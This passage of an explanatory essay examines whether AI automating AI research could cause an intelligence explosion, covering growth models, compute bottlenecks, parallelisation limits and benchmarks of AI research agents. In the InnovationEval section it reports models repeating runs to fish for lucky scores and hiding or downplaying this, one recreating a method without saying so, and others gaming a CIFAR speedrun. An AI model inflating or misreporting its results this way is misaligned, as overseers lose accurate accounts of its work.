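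*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a separate model that leads to a similar threshold. The model compares how much a gain in AI ability adds to later research with how quickly research gets harder. More money or chips can speed up progress without moving a company past the threshold, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving its own acceleration.

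Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together when none would alone. If each of two companies has a feedback strength of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Calculations based on one company could therefore underestimate the strength of the loop across the industry.

### Thorstad's objections

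In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for runaway improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI can't remove it.

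Jones's equation already includes this difficulty as β, and progress can still accelerate if research labour grows fast enough to make up for it. In Thorstad's chip example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the required effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for GPUs. Although chip research became much harder every decade, progress would have accelerated if the research workforce had grown in proportion to its own results.

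Thorstad's argument is stronger when applied to how long acceleration can last. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by assuming that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he points out that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field is weak evidence about later stages, when the easy discoveries have been made. Estimates of r from the past decade or two have the same limitation. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall. They see no reason for that to happen just above the human level, but they can't show how far above that level r would stay high.

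Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

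This doesn't rule out acceleration, because the condition concerns research output, not intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues note that the result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of ECI points, capability rises only linearly on that scale. But if each point also raises research productivity by the same percentage, research effort grows exponentially. In Ord's version, progress can accelerate without AI researchers becoming any more intelligent.

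The objection does limit what an explosion might achieve, since software could become thousands of times as efficient while test scores rise by only a few dozen points. But Thorstad's target, AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is more extreme than most recent forecasts. Davidson and Houlden's central forecast, for example, is several years of ordinary progress within one year, starting from AI that already matches top researchers.

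### Hall's earlier analysis

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall asked whether any machine could keep improving itself without limit. He found that researchers had tried to build such machines for half a century, and that even the most promising, such as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, soon ran out of new things to learn. Any program that learns quickly must favour some kinds of pattern over others, which limits what else it can learn.

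Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, because science as a whole keeps improving with no obvious ceiling. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others with different assumptions take over. A machine with human-level intelligence could in principle keep improving in the same way as part of a community. Hall inferred that self-improvement would take off only once there was a community of AI systems as able as research scientists, and would therefore be slower than many people feared.

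The need for a community now looks like a weak reason to expect a delay. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Hall also predicted that early human-level AI systems would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI could do well.

In the simple growth equation, every copy is a useful addition to the workforce, but Hall's account of why communities succeed is still a good reason for caution. Science benefits from people who disagree with the accepted view, such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move, while copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Developers could try to avoid this by training varied models or instructing copies to pursue different approaches.

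### Loops that add hardware

Keeping hardware fixed makes the effect of software easier to study, but companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just as AI becomes able to do research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two further loops. AI could design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories. The report gives rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself if regulation or conflict didn't interfere:

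| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% |

Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles their output, and any improvement in their design is then enough to make growth accelerate.

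Revenue already drives another loop. A company with a better model can earn more or attract more investment, buy more chips and data, and train an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops have to supply only the other 0.4 for progress to keep accelerating. But the economic loops depend on customers, investors and construction, so they would probably take much longer than a software-only loop.

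## Would a shortage of computation for experiments stop the acceleration?

The condition r > 1 includes only research labour. But an AI system with an idea for a better training method still has to test it, usually by training models on the same chips that run the AI researchers. If those experiments are essential, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips may achieve little. Tadepalli left experiment compute out of his simulations but acknowledged that it could hold back progress.

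### Where research compute goes

Small experiments can mislead, because some improvements help only in large training runs. Josephson argues that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Companies therefore test an idea at several sizes before they use it in a large training run.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

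The OpenAI figure is rough. Epoch AI relied on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The shares are also based on spending rather than the number of calculations. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, because jobs fail or researchers stop to look for errors, so final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the calculations.

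High spending on experiments shows that companies find them worth paying for, but not how well those companies would manage with far more researchers and no extra chips.

### How well can labour replace experiments?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. The standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

F = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

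- F is the effective research effort, which takes the place of labour in Jones's growth equation.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, whether human or AI.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1. Labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed:

- If σ is 0.5, F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.
- If σ is 1, F = √1,000 ≈ 32.
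- If σ is 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266.

The same thousandfold increase in labour can therefore double research effort or raise it 266-fold. With other amounts of labour, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
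| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. That limit is very low when σ is 0.5, but when σ is 0.83, research could still become 32 times as intensive on the same chips.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites estimates from the wider economy that correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would multiply research effort only about fivefold.

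### Opposite answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated wages, staff numbers, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used when wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in relative wages goes with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

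The first version uses raw research compute and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute could easily replace staff.

In the second version, what matters is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × K / T

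Here T is training compute, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

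The two results imply very different conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware:

| Elasticity | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (1 − weight of compute) > 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas become easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

The data don't show which of the two versions is correct. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the adjustment reversed the answer. The second relies on a very coarse assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. K/T is then always one third, so the number of near-frontier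 experiments never changes in their data. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Denain and Wu's breakdown suggests that companies spend several times as much on other research as on final runs, instead of a third as much. An error in this ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. And because training compute rose throughout the period, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

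### What if the elasticity is exactly 1?

The case in which σ is 1 lies between the two results. There is no ceiling in this case, but fixed compute still reduces the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate this reduction. In a competitive market, the weight of compute in the formula should equal its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. A broader calculation that includes staff shares gives about 75%. They use two-thirds, which reduces r to a third of its former value.

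A threefold cut in r is enough to reverse the usual conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review that Davidson co-wrote, reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing those by three gives 0.4 to 0.6. When Davidson and Houlden allowed for fixed experiment compute in their forecast, they reduced r only from 4 to 3. A threefold cut at that step would have lowered their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

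Research would still speed up when AI took over the work, since a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 10 even if compute has two-thirds of the weight. But progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson doubts that we can infer much about AI research from estimates based on factories. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also count workers without allowing for them becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median.

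Estimates of σ also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that companies at first struggle to use a sudden influx of workers, then invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. This adjustment can take a manufacturer decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks.

Davidson also lists ways in which plentiful labour could save compute. AI researchers could design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and improve every piece of code. They could also work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for existing models. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to testing an idea at a thousandth of full size. For these reasons he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and thinks σ most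 likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a lower ceiling.

Better software also makes experiments cheaper. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If efficiency is A, research effort becomes

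F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L).

It doubles whenever A doubles, whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is r > 1 again.

A sceptic can answer that companies need experiments close to the size of their largest models, and greater efficiency doesn't let them run more of those. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model, its next experiments have to be close to that model's size. Davidson replies that, if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

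The reply counters the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue on fixed hardware, because some of the decade's measured progress came from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. Companies were also hiring more researchers throughout the decade. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and might get better at it, but low-compute experiments may become less informative as the gap between them and frontier models widens.

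Chan and colleagues also argue that labour must matter, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. But losing researchers can slow progress greatly even if adding them would barely speed it up. The slowdown would be larger if compute were a bottleneck. With a tenth of the labour and the same compute, the formula gives 18% of the original research effort when σ is 0.5 and 43% when σ is 2.

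Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That is about five years' worth of recent progress from hardware and software together. He expects bottlenecks to matter little at first and much more later. The table above partly supports this. With ten times the labour, research effort at σ = 0.83 is almost the same as at σ = 1. It falls to a third of the σ = 1 level with 1,000 times the labour, and to one-sixteenth with 100,000 times.

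### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think economists have got most of what they can from theory and past data. Staff, chips and model sizes all grew together at the leading companies, so statistics can't easily separate their effects. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. They propose three kinds of experiment:

- Give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, compute is a weak bottleneck.
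- Test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The more reliably they do, the fewer large experiments a company needs.
- Vary the training data and the algorithms separately to see how much progress comes from each.

The 2026 experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, in which better data saved more compute than better recipes, was a small version of the third. The first would give the most direct evidence about σ, but a randomised trial with human researchers would probably have to run for months and could cover only a modest range of budgets. Using AI systems as the researchers might make it easier, since an experimenter could give identical copies different amounts of compute.

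Ho and Whitfill call experiments the best next step but doubt they will settle the question. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. One reader of their essay would rather study the weaknesses, such as poor generalisation or an inability to keep learning, that stop AI from doing real research tasks. Those weaknesses affect when AI could replace human researchers, but studying them wouldn't show how many chips the replacements would need.

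### Can millions of researchers work at once?

A company with plenty of chips could still find that its AI researchers get in each other's way or have to wait for each other. The numbers involved are very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to one working day. Dividing the first by the second gives

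10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

The usual growth models imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The parameter λ allows for duplicated work, but each doubling of the workforce still speeds up research by the same percentage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

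Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. He calls what sets this limit "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the ability to use it. The outcome then depends on how fast that ability improves:

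1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the speed of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

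An estimate of r above 1 therefore isn't enough to predict an explosion. In Trammell's model, an explosion cannot happen with fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, it may or may not happen.

He gives two reasons why AI research in particular is hard to divide. Many experiments have steps that must happen in order, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish any one of them sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They can't try every possibility at once, because even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

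Faster thinking helps with the first problem, up to a point. Suppose a project alternates between eight days of human thought and a two-day experiment. An AI researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes the thinking in about four hours, so the cycle shrinks from 10 days to 2.2. Even instant thinking would make the project at most five times as fast, unless the experiment also became shorter.

Trammell raises several objections to his own argument in his essay. AI researchers could become better at choosing which experiments to run, so they would need fewer rounds. Copies can share knowledge and code immediately, so automation might cause a large one-time increase in how many AI researchers can work together. The copies also won't leave to found rival companies. Trammell accepts that having near-identical copies is a weakness, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics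 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

These replies are good reasons to expect a high limit, and Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion. But they don't show that the limit would keep rising as fast as the number of AI researchers, as the first case requires. Almost nobody has tried to measure this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents a group can have before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

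### Waiting for training runs

The longest sequence of steps in AI research is usually the training run, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months.

Longer runs don't pay because methods and chips improve in the meantime. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts T years earlier, it can do T times as much calculation, but with older methods and chips that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is their combined yearly growth rate. The product, T × e^(−gT), is highest when T = 1/g. With software improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price,

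T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years,

which is the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports as its central estimate.

The same rule implies that a software explosion would shorten training runs. If chips stopped improving but software improved ten times as fast as now, the best length for a run would be 1 / (10 × ln 3) years, or about 33 days. A 33-day run uses an eighth of the compute of an 8.6-month run on the same chips, but software improving at that rate would make up the difference in about ten weeks.

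Companies could also avoid some full training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, but they consider it unclear how far this can go.

### More chips for experiments

If labour can't replace experiments, research effort can grow only as fast as experiment compute, which for now is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

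Epoch AI has argued that such growth will slow, because each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a new chip factory takes four to five years to build.

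## How well can AI systems improve AI today?

AI systems now help AI companies get more out of the chips they already own, which matters because new chip factories take years to build. These systems are good at improving a program when someone has chosen the goal and a computer can quickly score each attempt. They are much worse at inventing training methods that match the best human ones.

### Savings in working systems

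AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. The models suggest changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google applied it to a kernel (a small program that does one type of calculation on a chip) used to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures appear in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of recent discoveries.

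The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve did save training compute, but software progress at a factor of 3 a year produces a 1% saving about every three days.

OpenAI reports a larger saving from GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026. Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that predicts a larger model's next tokens so that the larger one can check several at once. This technique, which developers already knew, made OpenAI's token generation more than 15% more efficient and so saved inference compute.

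Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) works in a similar way on a smaller scale. Agents keep changing a training program to improve a defined score, and they have sped up his nanochat program.

### The NanoGPT races

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Gundlach used to measure software progress, is a race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed error on eight H100 GPUs. In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Over those records, the training time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

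Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. All four records saved training time, but METR did not judge any of them to be a deep idea. It gives several reasons for caution about what they show:

- The agents may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data.
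- Failed attempts don't appear in the record.
- A saving on a small model may not carry over to a large one.
- Training a model on text is only one part of AI research, so faster progress there may not speed up the rest.

The agents' developers also haven't disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people guided them, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents saved more compute than they used. METR found the agents' four records similar to recent human entries, so the records don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

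Shallow ideas can still produce large gains. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a newly released software library. That leaves about 1.5-fold for deeper ideas such as Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But many of the easy changes borrowed methods that researchers had worked out elsewhere, and ideas invented within the contest contributed 1.6-fold.

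The company Prime Intellect ran a more controlled test in August 2026. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, in which each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents tried to reach the NanoGPT error target in as few training steps as possible, where a step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters. They started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times and get an average error so low that luck would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

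The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps and so closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%

of the gap. Here is how it compares with some of the others:

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
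| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 needed almost eight more days to double its first-day gain. The exact ranking is uncertain because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

Fable 5's version takes 17% fewer steps than the one it started from. That saves compute if each step uses about as much compute as before. The contest doesn't measure this, and some optimisers do more arithmetic per step. The search used about 1,700 GPU-hours, plus the compute needed to run Fable 5.

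None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and the best models did better because they experimented more carefully. After other parts of the program had changed, Opus 5 retried a setting that had not helped earlier and set a new record. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

Other tests give less impressive results. Prime Intellect cites one by the company Intology, in which agents with eight H100 GPUs recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. The results depend on which agents are tested, how long they run and where they start.

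### Has public progress sped up?

If AI were already making it much easier to improve software, progress on public problems should have accelerated. METR examined seven long-running series of records and by August 2026 had found no clear acceleration in any of them.

Several of these series hold the hardware fixed, so they measure progress from software alone. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 on the same machine, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for the kind of planning problems that linear programming solves, improved by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. The company doesn't credit AI with any of these gains in its announcements.

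AI systems have set records in a race to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A system from the company Hiverge cut the best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Fable 5 later achieved 1.828 seconds, but the organisers had not accepted that time by August. METR warns of specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved an older record mostly by shortening the training schedule. These changes saved compute but introduced no new idea.

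Other kinds of discovery have sped up sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, had 6 reported security flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, at least 18 of them found by AI. METR suggests the difference may be because people have spent far more on using AI to look for flaws, algorithms are harder for AI to improve, or companies are keeping their algorithmic gains secret.

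There is a serious possibility that leading companies are keeping some of their progress secret. METR also points out that Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing frontier language models, so Anthropic's own staff may get more help from AI than outsiders can. The public record is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed software progress everywhere, but weak evidence about what happens inside the leading companies.

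### What the companies report

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The program is very small, and Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so there is no reason to expect the same gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast improvement in less than a year.

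OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes harder tasks. In one, the agent has five hours and a single H100 GPU to post-train a small open model of up to 4 billion parameters. It chooses the training data and method itself, and gets full marks for matching the developers' own tuned version of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. Post-training uses compute to make a model more capable, and OpenAI doesn't report that Sol found a new method for doing this.

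OpenAI also tested the models on 41 real bugs from its own research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra fixed only some of them, though more than earlier models did. Finding bugs matters when the amount of hardware is fixed, because a bug can waste an entire experiment.

OpenAI concluded in July that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for self-improvement in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, that level meant help comparable to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the level, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with it, does not reach that level.

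Under Anthropic's stricter test, a model must be able to replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing them, and later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as well below its human researchers and engineers. The two companies' ratings are compatible, since a model can be a very useful assistant without being able to do the whole job. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it had tried on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee.

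The companies also publish productivity figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold. This is the figure that fell short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, and expects the fourfold one to be somewhat high too. It also says that human review of Claude's code has become a new bottleneck.

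OpenAI's researchers rely on agents just as heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

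OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August. The company's available compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be credited to AI alone. These figures show AI using more compute to get more research done, but not how much research a fixed stock of chips could support.

### Tests of discovery

Anthropic's best example of open-ended research is an April 2026 AI safety project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

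The agents found a better method for this problem, and they proposed and ran every experiment themselves. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the goal wasn't to save compute.

Anthropic also tested judgement, picking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Different Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

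Epoch AI's InnovationEval is the most direct test of whether AI can invent a training method. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an agent tries to match a recent human discovery without having seen it. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their gains with those from SDPO.

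On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it already had access to. Much of Sol's gain came from using more compute, as its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement, and neither model found anything new.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely.

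Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI used them to test whether models could implement the idea once they knew it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, without saying so, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. InnovationEval covers just one human discovery so far, and a different one might have been easier or harder.

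In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both of the resulting papers. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result agrees with an earlier benchmark, *InnovatorBench*, in which older models showed promise on research tasks that were mostly programming but struggled with those that involved designing algorithms.

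AI can make major discoveries in other fields. METR reports that Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, a problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list for the next century. One likely reason for the difference is that mathematical results are easier to check. Checking a counterexample or a formal proof takes little compute and the result doesn't depend on chance, while testing a new training method takes many training runs and the results vary from run to run.

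### What this means for progress on fixed hardware

AI can already find ways to save compute on a fixed stock of chips, but most of the savings in working systems are small. Making training three times as efficient would take about 110 separate savings of 1%, like AlphaEvolve's, or eight improvements of 15%. Large companies have thousands of programs and settings to improve, so a gain that large is possible, though each further saving would probably be harder to find.

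A small saving can still exceed the computing power used to find it. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, so a 1% saving on a run of that size would be 28,000 chip-hours. That is roughly 17 times what Fable 5's experiments used in its best NanoGPT run, although the chips were different and the comparison leaves out the computing power used to run Fable 5 itself. The saving also has to work on a large model, which a company can confirm only with larger experiments.

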